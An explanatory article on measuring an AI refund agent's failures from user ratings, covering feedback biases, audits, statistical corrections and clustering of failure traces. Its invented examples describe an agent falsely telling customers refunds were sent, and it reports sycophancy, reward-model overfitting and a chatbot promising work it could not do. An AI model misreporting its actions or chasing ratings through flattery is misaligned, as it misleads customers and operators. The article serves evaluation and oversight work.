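The shop can reduce this error by judging refusals against its policy and reporting the ratings of refusals separately. This would show that some of the 440 thumbs-down on successful runs were complaints about the rules. Reviewers should also check a sample of runs with a thumbs-up, especially those in which the agent paid out. A customer who receives $80 for a $60 order has little reason to complain, so a review of thumbs-down alone would miss an agent that overpays.

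### Ratings at the end of a conversation

Users often wait until the end of a conversation to click, so the rated message may not be the one that deserves the rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a product with millions of users, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the language model behind these characters between January 2024 and April 2025. It aimed to make people chat more, rather than to complete tasks correctly.

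Users could react to the chatbot's last message with an emoji, including a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The team trained models to predict these reactions. The thumbs-up model estimated the probability that a user would give a possible reply a thumbs-up, given the conversation so far. In a small study, its scores correlated highly with those of Meta's preference model, which the team had trained on annotators' choices between two replies to the same conversation. But Nie and colleagues then found four biases in the models of user reactions.

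The first was delayed feedback, where users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that came later. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long answers over questions. In the blender example, the agent might have avoided its mistake by asking whether the blender was damaged on arrival, but few customers would have rated that question.

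Users also tended to give a thumbs-up while saying goodbye, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. These ratings linked approval to flattery, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

Another bias arose because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict reactions by identifying the activity instead of evaluating the reply. Suppose the refund agent also tracks parcels, and that 90% of ratings on parcel questions are positive but only 40% of those on refund requests are. If both kinds of request receive equally many ratings, a model could predict 75% of the ratings correctly without using the replies, by predicting thumbs-up for every parcel question and thumbs-down for every refund request.

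Finally, the models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. A user who is already delighted may approve of whatever comes next, so the last reply gets credit for the earlier ones.

Nie and colleagues do not report how large these biases were, and a companion chatbot is very different from an agent that handles refunds. Delayed feedback and the influence of earlier messages seem most likely to apply to such an agent, since it also works through many steps before the user sees a result.

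### Why Meta kept the signal for selecting data

Meta's team decided not to use the thumbs-up model directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a chatbot to give replies that score higher. The team judged that the four biases made the signal too easy to exploit. A chatbot could raise its score by flattering users more and asking them fewer questions.

The team still used the signal to choose training examples. An existing model wrote several replies to each of many real prompts. The team scored the replies mainly with the preference model, using predicted user reactions as an additional score, and added the best reply to the next training set if it scored high enough. A biased score does less damage here because it only affects the choice among a handful of existing replies. The damage may still build up if each new version learns from replies selected with the same bias.

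The failure of version 12 was another reason for caution. Before each release, the team measured how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testing. In a live test against the previous version, how regularly people used the chatbot barely changed (+0.05%), and active users used it 2.9% less.

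Nie and colleagues attribute this failure to overfitting. The chatbot had learned to get high scores from a reward model fitted to user conversations, including for replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Annotators' preferences supplied the main part of the reward, so the thumbs ratings alone did not cause the failure. The team later treated a win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better.

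An operator who uses ratings only for diagnosis can handle the timing problem more simply, by having the reviewer read the whole run after a thumbs-down on the last message and by counting ratings on goodbyes separately. Comparing two replies to the same conversation, as Meta's annotators did, also removes the effects of the activity and the earlier mood, because both replies share them.

### Who rates, and about what

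A shop is more likely to learn of its agent's failure if the customer likes to give ratings or cares a lot about the result. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds for laptops and 100 for phone cables. If 20 laptop customers and only 2 cable customers press thumbs-down, wrongly refused laptop refunds will look ten times as common, although the agent failed equally often with both products.

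Expertise also affects which failures users report. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. They suggest that programmers can check an answer and are inclined to object when it is wrong. In creative writing, the typical failure was a reply that missed what the user wanted, and neither the user nor the AI mentioned it. Few complaints in such a field may only mean that mistakes are hard to spot.

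People who choose to take part may also differ from those who don't. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, users could opt in to hearing a story from the agent, and those who did generally rated the conversation higher. The story may have pleased them, or people already enjoying the conversation may have been more willing to listen. A shop that collects only volunteered ratings can't tell such explanations apart either.

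If operators report results separately for each kind of task, they won't mistake a change in the mix of requests for a change in the agent. They can also limit how much any one group contributes. When Meta's team selected user conversations for training, it capped each character's share at 3%, however popular the character was. The random sampling described earlier reduces the dependence on volunteers. None of these steps recovers failures that a whole group of users cannot see.

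### Hidden failures in the refund agent's ratings

Hidden failures make up 42% of the refund agent's failures (5,000 of 12,000) but only 4% of its thumbs-down ratings (40 of 1,040). Dividing each outcome's ratings by its number of runs shows how often customers rate it up or down.

| True outcome (invented figures) | Thumbs-down per 1,000 runs | Thumbs-up per 1,000 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success | 5 | 30 |
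| Visible failure | 80 | 5 |
| Hidden failure | 8 | 17 |

Visible failures are ten times as likely as hidden ones to get a thumbs-down. Hidden failures get about twice as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, because most of the customers who rate them believe their money is coming.

The shop's ratings could therefore improve even if its agent got worse. Suppose a new version turns 1,000 visible failures into hidden ones by promising customers a refund where the old version told them that the payment system had rejected it. At the rates in the table, thumbs-down would fall from 1,040 to 968 and thumbs-up would rise from 2,760 to 2,772. The agent would fail just as often, but another 1,000 customers would be waiting for refunds that had not been sent.

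## Measuring how much a rating tells you

The invented figures for the refund agent include the true outcome of every run, so we can calculate how likely a run with a thumbs-down is to have really failed. A real shop has to estimate the same numbers from a sample.

### From a click to a probability

Three numbers determine how likely it is that a run with a thumbs-down failed. The failure rate π is the share of all runs that fail. The hit rate h is the share of failed runs that get a thumbs-down, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of successful runs that get one. Bayes' rule combines them:

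P(failure | thumbs-down) = π·h / (π·h + (1 − π)·f)

The refund agent fails in 12% of runs. Customers give a thumbs-down to 600 of the 12,000 failures, so h is 5%, and to 440 of the 88,000 successes, so f is 0.5%. The probability that a run with a thumbs-down failed is therefore 0.0060 / (0.0060 + 0.0044), or 58%, which matches the direct count of 600 failures among 1,040 thumbs-down. A run with a thumbs-up has a 4% chance of having failed (120 of 2,760). An unrated run has an 11.7% chance, close to the 12% average, so a missing rating is nearly uninformative.

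The likelihood ratio, h/f, measures how strong the evidence from one click is. Here it is 10, so a thumbs-down multiplies the odds of failure by ten, from 12:88 to 120:88. The probability of failure after a thumbs-down also depends on how often the agent fails. If engineers cut the failure rate to 2% and customers kept the same rating habits, the odds after a thumbs-down would be 20:98, and only 17% of the runs rated thumbs-down would be failures. An increase in the share of false alarms may therefore mean that the agent has improved.

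The likelihood ratio is 16 for visible failures but 1.6 for hidden ones. A reviewer looking for hidden failures would find slightly more of them by opening runs at random, because they are slightly rarer among runs with a thumbs-down than among all runs.

### Wrong ratings and unrepresentative ratings

The share of negative ratings is a poor estimate of the failure rate because some ratings are wrong and because the rated runs are not typical of all runs.

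| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of ratings that are negative | 1,040 / 3,800 | 27% |
| Share of rated runs that failed | 720 / 3,800 | 19% |
| Share of all runs that failed | 12,000 / 100,000 | 12% |

If reviewers correctly relabelled all 3,800 rated runs, they would remove the 440 successes that got a thumbs-down from the failure count and add the 120 failures that got a thumbs-up. This would reduce the estimated failure rate from 27% to 19%. The remaining error is selection bias, which arises because rated runs differ from unrated ones. Customers rated 6% of failures but only 3.5% of successes, so the rated runs contain too many failures.

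If ten times as many customers rated the agent in the same way, the shop would only have a more precise estimate of 27%.

Selection bias can also make an agent look better than it is. Customers rate only 2.5% of hidden failures, a smaller share than of successes. If all 12,000 failures were hidden, correctly relabelling every rated run would still give a failure rate of only about 9%.

### A random audit

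The shop can avoid both errors by auditing a random sample. It draws 400 of the month's 100,000 runs, whether or not anyone rated them, and waits until any promised refunds are due. Reviewers then read each run's trace, the rules in force on the day of the run, and the payment record. They should not see the customer's rating, since it could influence their judgment.

Two reviewers label each run independently as a success, a visible failure or a hidden failure. Suppose they agree on whether the run failed in 380 of the 400 cases. That is 95%, but failures are rare, so high agreement is easy to reach. Two people who each called a random 12% of runs failures would agree on 0.12² + 0.88², or 79%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score, allows for this:

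κ = (0.95 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.76

A third reviewer can settle the 20 disagreements. If many of them concern the same situation, such as damaged goods, the shop should check whether its rules for that situation are clear.

On average, the audit would find 48 failures, or 12%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 3 percentage points, so the shop could report a failure rate of roughly 9% to 15%. The margin depends on the number of runs audited and hardly at all on the total number of runs. The shop would have to audit 1,600 runs to halve it.

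Asking random customers for a rating would not replace the audit, because they could not report the hidden failures.

The shop can also use the audit to estimate the hit rate for each type of failure, but the 400 random runs include only about four with a thumbs-down. Reviewers therefore need to label a separate sample of, say, 200 of the 1,040 runs with a thumbs-down. If 54% of the sample are visible failures and 4% are hidden ones, the 1,040 runs include about 560 visible and 40 hidden failures. Based on the random audit, there are about 7,000 visible and 5,000 hidden failures in total. The hit rate is then 560 / 7,000, or 8%, for visible failures and 40 / 5,000, or 0.8%, for hidden ones. The other 440 thumbs-down were given to successful runs, and dividing 440 by the 88,000 successes gives the false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

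These estimates are rough. The audit measures the share of visible failures to within about 2.5 percentage points, and that uncertainty alone means their hit rate could be anywhere from 6% to 12%.

### Correcting the count

Once the shop has estimates of h and f, it can try to work backwards from the number of thumbs-down to the failure rate. If p is the share of all runs with a thumbs-down, then

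p = π·h + (1 − π)·f, and so π = (p − f) / (h − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. The correction also works for customers' ratings. For the refund agent, p is 1.04%, and (0.0104 − 0.005) / (0.05 − 0.005) gives the correct 12%.

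This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in h and f. Suppose the shop took both rates from the 400 audited runs, and 2 of the 48 failures had a thumbs-down. If 2 of the 352 successes also had a thumbs-down, the estimated failure rate would be 13%. If only 1 did, it would be 19%, and if 3 did, it would be 6%. A single click would therefore move the estimate by six or seven percentage points, while counting the failures in the same audit gives 12%, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

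The problem comes from dividing by h − f, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Thumbs-down ratings have a J of only 0.045, because most customers never rate anything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the effect of errors in the assumed hit and false-alarm rates grows in proportion to 1/J, which is about 22 here. The paper recommends reporting J and its uncertainty before relying on a corrected estimate.

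The correction can also mislead if the shop reuses old error rates for a new version of the agent. In the earlier example, a new version turned 1,000 visible failures into hidden ones, and thumbs-down ratings fell from 1,040 to 968. With the old rates, the formula gives a failure rate of 10.4%. The shop would report an improvement, although the agent still failed in 12% of runs.

Fiedler found a similar problem in real data. Two language models graded two smaller models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In a simulation where the difference in J reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

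A safer approach starts from the audit and uses the cheap signal only to adjust it. Fiedler examines one such method, PPI++, which calculates

estimated failure rate = failure rate in the audit + λ × (share flagged in all runs − share flagged in the audit).

If the audited runs happen to contain more thumbs-down than usual, they probably contain more failures too, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ controls the size of this adjustment and is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

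This formula also shows that the thumbs add little to the measurement of the failure rate. With the best λ, the refund agent's thumbs-down reduce the variance of the audit estimate by about 2%, as much as auditing eight more runs would. A language model that read every trace, caught 70% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successes would reduce the variance by about 27%, as much as auditing roughly 145 more runs. Lee and colleagues use those error rates in their main illustration.

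Thumbs-down ratings are much more useful than random sampling for finding failures. Reviewing all 1,040 runs rated thumbs-down would turn up 600 failures, while reviewing 1,040 random runs would turn up about 125.

### Weighting by the chance of being rated

Inverse weighting addresses selection bias by letting each rated run stand for similar runs that nobody rated. If customers rate one in ten runs of a certain kind, each rated run of that kind counts ten times.

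Suppose customers are more likely to rate the refund agent when the order was expensive, and reviewers have relabelled all the rated runs.

| Order value (invented figures) | All runs | Rated runs | Weight | Failures among rated runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over $100 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 540 | 5,400 |
| $100 or less | 80,000 | 1,800 | 44.4 | 180 | 8,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,800 | | 720 | 13,400 |

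Weighting reduces the estimated failure rate from 19% to 13.4%. The estimate stays above 12% because customers with orders of the same value are still slightly more likely to rate a failure than a success.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (2026) does the same with topics. It estimates quality within each topic, then weights the topics by their share of all interactions instead of their share of the ratings. This is valid only if, within a topic, the chance of getting a rating doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. But the paper itself notes that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, and weighting by topic can remove only the part of that imbalance that comes from differences between topics.

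Weighting can fail in several other ways:

- **Nobody rates some runs.** If the buttons don't appear in the shop's phone app, ratings from the website cannot represent app users unless the agent works equally well for both.
- **Some ratings are very rare.** If customers rate one in 1,000 runs of some kind, a single rating counts as 1,000 runs, and one unusual customer can change the total.
- **The ratings themselves are wrong.** If the shop knew exactly how likely customers were to rate each type of outcome, but weighted the original clicks instead of corrected labels, the estimated failure rate would be 21%.

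The shop can compare the weighted estimate with its random audit. In this example, the remaining error of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the audit's margin of error of 3 points, so the shop could not detect it.

### Several ratings of the same behaviour

Many customers may rate the same behaviour, such as refusing a refund for damaged goods after 30 days. Several independent ratings provide better evidence than one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, give a simple rule for combining them. Let C be the chance that a rating is right, and let d be the number of thumbs-down minus the number of thumbs-up. The probability that the behaviour is wrong is then

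C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

The formula comes from comparing how likely the ratings are if the behaviour is wrong with how likely they are if it is right. If it is wrong, each thumbs-down has probability C and each thumbs-up has probability 1 − C. If it is right, these probabilities swap. Each thumbs-up therefore cancels one thumbs-down, leaving the surplus d, so ten thumbs-down and eight thumbs-up give the same result as two thumbs-down alone. With C = 0.8 and d = 2, the probability that the behaviour is wrong is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94.

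Griffith and colleagues wrote the formula for training, where a teacher labels an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". They tested it with a simulated teacher in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher labelled every move, and its labels helped the agent learn faster in both games even when only 55% of them were right. When the true C was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned about as slowly as without a teacher. Assuming C = 1 happened to speed up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead an agent to settle on a bad strategy, especially when feedback is rare. A later survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), notes that other researchers have since validated the approach with human trainers.

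The formula makes assumptions that often fail for customer ratings. It assumes the behaviour is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone rates it. If only 12% of such behaviours are wrong, the 94% in the example falls to 69%. It also assumes the ratings are independent, so the shop should not count several clicks by one angry customer separately.

Finally, the formula assumes that raters know the right answer and only occasionally give the wrong label. Overall, 3,240 of the refund agent's 3,800 ratings are right, or 85%. But for hidden failures, only 40 of 125 are right, or 32%. Ten customers rating a false promise of a refund would typically give three thumbs-down and seven thumbs-up. With C set to 0.8, the formula would give a 99.6% probability that the promise was fine, and more ratings would push it higher.

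### Estimating the error rates without an audit

The Dawid-Skene method estimates which behaviours are wrong and how often raters make mistakes at the same time, without any audited labels. Suppose customers have given four of the refund agent's behaviours ten ratings each, with 8, 6, 1 and 1 thumbs-down. The method works as follows:

1. Use the share of thumbs-down as a first guess at the probability that each behaviour is wrong. This gives 80%, 60%, 10% and 10%.
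2. Use these guesses to estimate the raters' error rates. Here, wrong behaviours get a thumbs-down about 64% of the time and right ones about 24%.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to recalculate the probability for each behaviour. The behaviour with six thumbs-down rises from 60% to 92%, and the two with one thumbs-down fall from 10% to under 1%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

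After the next round, the estimated hit rate rises to 70% and the estimated false-alarm rate falls to 12%. The raters now appear more accurate because their ratings are consistent with one another. But customers who miss the same errors also give consistent ratings. If nearly all of them approve of a false promise, Dawid-Skene will classify the promise as correct and the few objections as mistakes. A random audit is still necessary to find such errors.

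### Learning an agent's blind spots

An operator can also use noisy labels to predict where an agent is likely to fail in situations that nobody has rated. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that had learned in a simulator and then faced a world with features the simulator lacked. For example, a self-driving car whose simulator had no ambulances cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from an ordinary one, so it drives on when it should pull over. A perceived situation is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look that way to it.

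The refund agent would have such a blind spot if its order records did not show whether goods arrived damaged. It could not tell late returns of damaged goods from other late returns. Refusing a refund would be right for most late returns but wrong for the cracked blender, so the same behaviour would receive both kinds of label.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used Dawid-Skene to combine the conflicting labels for each situation, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots from features the agent could observe. This works only if blind spots correlate with those features, as they would if ambulances tended to be large vehicles. Because blind spots were rare, the researchers repeated the known examples during training, then adjusted the classifier's threshold so it did not predict too many.

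Tests of the method used two simple games, with a program in place of a human labeller. Taking the most common label for each situation worked poorly because "acceptable" labels outnumbered the rare warnings. Dawid-Skene did much better when the program labelled randomly chosen situations.

The classifier's performance depended heavily on how the program chose those situations. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every blind spot without false alarms. In one game, with a labeller that accepted only the best action, the classifier scored 0.99 on new situations after training on random ones, but only 0.46 when the labeller watched the agent play and corrected it. The labels were equally accurate in both cases, but the corrections covered a narrower set of situations. With a more lenient labeller, the scores were 0.70 for random situations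 and 0.52 for corrections.

Even an imperfect classifier was useful for deciding when the agent should ask for help. In the other game, with the lenient labeller, an agent that never asked averaged −316. One that used a classifier trained on corrections asked in 14% of situations and averaged −125. An agent that always asked averaged about 13.

These results come from simple games with a simulated labeller, so the exact scores mean little for a refund agent. But customer ratings have the same weakness as the corrections, since they cover only the runs that customers choose to rate. The shop could add its audited runs to the training data and use the classifier to select unrated runs for review.

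### How much an explanation adds

Researchers disagree about how much models can learn from the explanations users give in their next message. Most of the evidence is about single chatbot answers, not whole agent runs.

Liu and colleagues found mixed results when they tested whether a user's objection helps a model write a better answer. They took conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and had GPT-4o-mini write two new ones, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the objection. On one set of chats, a reward model preferred the answer written with the objection in 48% of cases when the reward model could also read the objection, and in 19% when it could not.

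The researchers then trained two small models on these new answers. The table shows how the models scored when the training data came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The two tests use different scales.

| Model and test | Trained on answers written without feedback | Trained on answers written with feedback |
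|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback raised scores on the easier test but lowered them on the harder one. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model worse at following detailed instructions.

They also tried a training method that used only whether each message was positive or negative, the closest equivalent to a thumbs rating. When trained this way on WildChat data, Mistral-7B improved on both MT-Bench and WildBench, while Vicuna-7B barely changed on MT-Bench and got slightly worse on WildBench.

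*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that feedback can help despite its noise. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert one of four kinds of error into each, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The model also wrote short user complaints containing different amounts of information. Two models then tried to improve the answers with or without a complaint, and a stronger model, given the correct fix, checked whether they had succeeded.

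| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that its answer was wrong produced about a third of the improvement that came from explaining how to fix it. But it reduced Gemini's success at fixing reversed cause and effect from 84.8% to 79.6%. The tests with less informative feedback used fewer examples, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

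A thumbs-down on the refund agent would probably help less than the complaint did in this experiment. Every answer in the experiment contained an error, so the complaint was always justified, but only 58% of the refund agent's thumbs-down ratings follow a failure. A model told to correct the responses behind the other 42% might replace a correct refusal with an undeserved refund.

The researchers argue that earlier studies underestimated how much feedback helps because automatic judges missed the improvements. They selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed an error only when given feedback, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the answers produced with and without it. The judge picked the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases. In the rest, it picked the answer that still contained the error or called a tie. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. For Qwen3-8B's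 answers, it picked the corrected one in 80.8% of cases, probably because the smaller model's errors were easier to spot.

In real conversations, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's corrected answer in only 34% of cases. This result is less reliable than the one for inserted errors, because the researchers had no independent record of the right answer. Their automatic check of whether a revision had resolved the complaint agreed only weakly with human reviewers (kappa 0.24, versus 0.81 for inserted errors).

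Biased judging could explain part of the disagreement, since Liu and colleagues relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as a judge. This explanation doesn't settle whether feedback helps in training, because *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested revisions but trained no models.

The studies also selected complaints differently. Liu and colleagues kept all the negative messages they detected, including requests for more information. For its tests on real conversations, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* kept only complaints that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which excluded just over half. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, reflects one user's needs and does not show that the original recipe was wrong.

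## Grouping rated runs into candidate failure patterns

If reviewers at the invented shop opened all 1,040 runs with a thumbs-down, they would find 600 separate failures but still have no list of the mistakes the agent keeps making. To make that list, they would have to group runs with the same fault. A cluster is a group of runs with similar descriptions, and it is only a candidate pattern until someone has checked it.

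### The procedure

1. Select the runs with a thumbs-down. For each one, pick a run with a thumbs-up that matches it in the kind of request, the size of the order and the version of the agent.
2. Have a language model read each trace and write a short account of what went wrong, citing the step. The model may also answer that it found no fault.
3. Convert each account into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together.
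4. Run a clustering algorithm, which groups accounts whose embeddings are close.
5. Have a language model name each cluster after comparing its members with similar runs outside it.
6. Have a person read the clusters, merge duplicates, split mixtures and discard clusters that contain no fault.

Matching is necessary because customers' satisfaction tends to depend on whether they get their money. Without it, the clearest difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down runs would be that the agent refused a refund in the thumbs-down runs, which is often correct. Few customers give a thumbs-up to a refusal, so the shop may have to compare against unrated refusals, although some of those will be failures too.

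Few hidden failures get a thumbs-down, so the shop can add the ones found in its random audit, along with runs in which customers objected in words. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a similar search at OpenAI. Language models looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, judged whether ChatGPT had caused this, and quoted their evidence. They then clustered these diagnoses. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one example, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.

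### Writing the accounts

Traces are hard to compare directly because they are long and most of their content is routine. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and all eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the logs what a system had done. Their tool summarises a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions and the individual operations. In a test, 12 developers found more potential errors with these summaries than with the operation logs alone.

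A description of a run can be short if it is written for clustering. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that analyses the failed runs of a web-search agent. The model must return a short category name, one sentence describing the recurring failure, the point in a run where it appears, and a hint for preventing it. If an existing category fits, the model reuses its name.

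The shop would need to change two things in this prompt. It describes the run as a failure and supplies the correct answer, but 42% of the refund agent's thumbs-down ratings follow successful runs. A model that has to explain a failure in those runs may invent one, so the prompt would need to let it report no fault. The prompt also includes only the first 1,800 characters of the trace, which would cut off many failed payments because they come near the end of a run.

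For the cracked blender case, a useful account of the failure would be "Step 3: fetched the ordinary returns policy after the customer had reported damage." Software can check that step 3 exists and was a policy lookup, and a reviewer can go straight to it. Models often pick the wrong step, though, so the cited step is only a starting point for the review.

### Why whole traces group by topic

An embedding reflects everything in a text, and the fault may be a single line of the trace. A trace about a blender also contains the product description, the delivery details, the policy and several polite messages. Skipping the accounts and embedding the traces themselves would be simpler, but the fault might then have little effect on the embedding.

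A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a trace's embedding is 0.95t + 0.05f, where t represents the topic and f the fault. Both have length 1, and different topics and faults have nothing in common. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare embeddings, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For two traces it would be

- same topic, different faults: 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.997
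- same fault, different topics: 0.05² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.003

A clustering algorithm would therefore group all the blender runs together, whatever the agent did wrong. If the topic has a weight of 0.3 in each run's account and the fault has a weight of 0.7, two runs that share only a topic have a similarity of 0.16, while two that share only a fault have a similarity of 0.84, so runs with the same fault end up together. The length of the irrelevant text affects real embeddings in a similar way, although they are not simple sums like this.

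*ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding the weaknesses of language models, embeds a description of the problem together with a model-written description of how the answer differed from the correct one. Including the problem helps if a fault occurs only with certain requests, but it could also split one fault into separate groups by product. The refund agent's accounts should leave out the product unless it is relevant to the fault.

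### Six complaints and two clusters

Suppose the shop allows 60 days for returning damaged goods, and the blender run and five others produce the accounts below. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation.

| Run | Product and complaint | Account | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blender: "I told you it came broken" | Step 3: fetched the ordinary returns policy for a damaged item | (0.90, 0.10) |
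| B | Lamp: "The shade was in pieces" | Step 2: treated a report of damage as an ordinary late return | (0.80, 0.20) |
| C | Blender: "You said refunded. Nothing on my card" | Step 5: said the refund was sent after the payment was rejected | (0.10, 0.90) |
| D | Kettle: "It arrived cracked, why does the date matter?" | Step 3: applied the 30-day limit to a damaged item | (0.85, 0.05) |
| E | Lamp: "A week later and still no money" | Step 6: promised a refund after a payment error | (0.20, 0.80) |
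| F | Coat: "Your policy is ridiculous" | Step 4: refused a refund because 30 days had passed | (0.50, 0.20) |

In this example, the agent was right to refuse the coat return because the customer had simply changed their mind after 45 days, but the model still reported a fault.

Density clustering finds regions where many points lie close together. In a simple version, the algorithm links any two runs less than 0.2 apart. The distance between A and B is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14. A and D are 0.07 apart, B and D 0.16, and C and E 0.14. All other pairs are at least 0.3 apart. The algorithm therefore finds one cluster of damaged goods (A, B and D) and one of false promises (C and E). It labels F as noise because F belongs to no cluster.

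In k-means, the analyst instead chooses the number of clusters, k, and a starting centre for each. The algorithm assigns every run to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and starting centres at A and C, the coat joins the damaged goods because it is 0.41 from A and 0.81 from C, and it stays there after the centres move. With k = 3 and F as the third starting centre, the coat would get its own cluster, but the shop would have to know in advance that it needed three clusters.

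Many complaints will fit no pattern, so density clustering suits them better. *ProbeLLM* uses HDBSCAN, a density method that does not depend on one fixed distance. The results of any density method still depend on its settings, such as the smallest group that counts as a cluster.

### Naming and correcting the clusters

To avoid names that also fit correct behavior, *ProbeLLM* shows the model nearby cases that did not fail as well as the failures. Given only A, B and D, a model might name their cluster "refuses refunds after 30 days", which also describes the coat run and every other correct refusal of a late return. After comparing the three runs with the coat run, it could name the cluster "applies the ordinary return period to goods that arrived damaged". It might name the other cluster "promises a refund after the payment has failed".

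If the model has described one fault in two ways, the person reviewing the clusters can merge the two. A cluster of false promises may contain both runs in which the payment failed and runs in which the agent never attempted it. These probably need different repairs, so the reviewer should split them. If a cluster consists of correct refusals, the reviewer removes it from the list of faults, though the shop may still want to know that customers dislike the rule behind the refusals.

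Reviewers can also give the model written corrections and have it group the runs again. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which charts the errors of language models, includes a clustering prompt that requires the model to address any earlier user feedback and explain how it did so.

A language model can also group the runs without embeddings. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model reads one failed trace at a time, infers the most likely cause and compares it with the descriptions of the existing clusters. It then assigns the trace to a cluster, renames a cluster whose description has become misleading, or creates a new one. This method doesn't require choosing a distance or a number of clusters, but the result may depend on the order of the traces. If the blender came first and the model named its cluster "refuses late returns", the coat would also fit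 that description. The shop could shuffle the traces and repeat the process to see which clusters reappear.

### Finding patterns in other ways

Reading traces by hand is still the best way to notice something nobody expected, but it limits the sample size, and small samples miss rare failures. Roig's 900 traces included only 30 for each combination of model and task, and a typical trace was tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that it won't appear in 30 randomly chosen runs.

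A fixed taxonomy starts with the categories instead. The best-known example for agents is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), it contains 14 failure modes derived from hundreds of annotated traces. Using the same categories every month makes it easy to see whether a known failure is becoming more common. But MAST covers failures in systems of several cooperating agents, and no general list could include the shop's rule about damaged goods.

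*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* presents AdaMAST, a method in which a model derives failure categories from a system's own traces, without human annotation. The researchers tested it on TRAIL, a benchmark of agent traces with errors labelled by experts. AdaMAST's categories recovered the experts' labels better than the categories TRAIL's creators wrote by hand. MAST, a general list of failure categories, remained a strong competitor throughout the experiments, so a general list is a reasonable starting point for an operator with few traces.

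A language model can also describe what separates thumbs-down runs from thumbs-up runs. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues introduced D5, a general method for comparing two collections of texts. A language model reads samples from both collections and proposes differences, such as "the agent ignores a report of damage". The method then checks each proposal across the collections and removes those that are true of both, such as "the agent mentions the 30-day limit".

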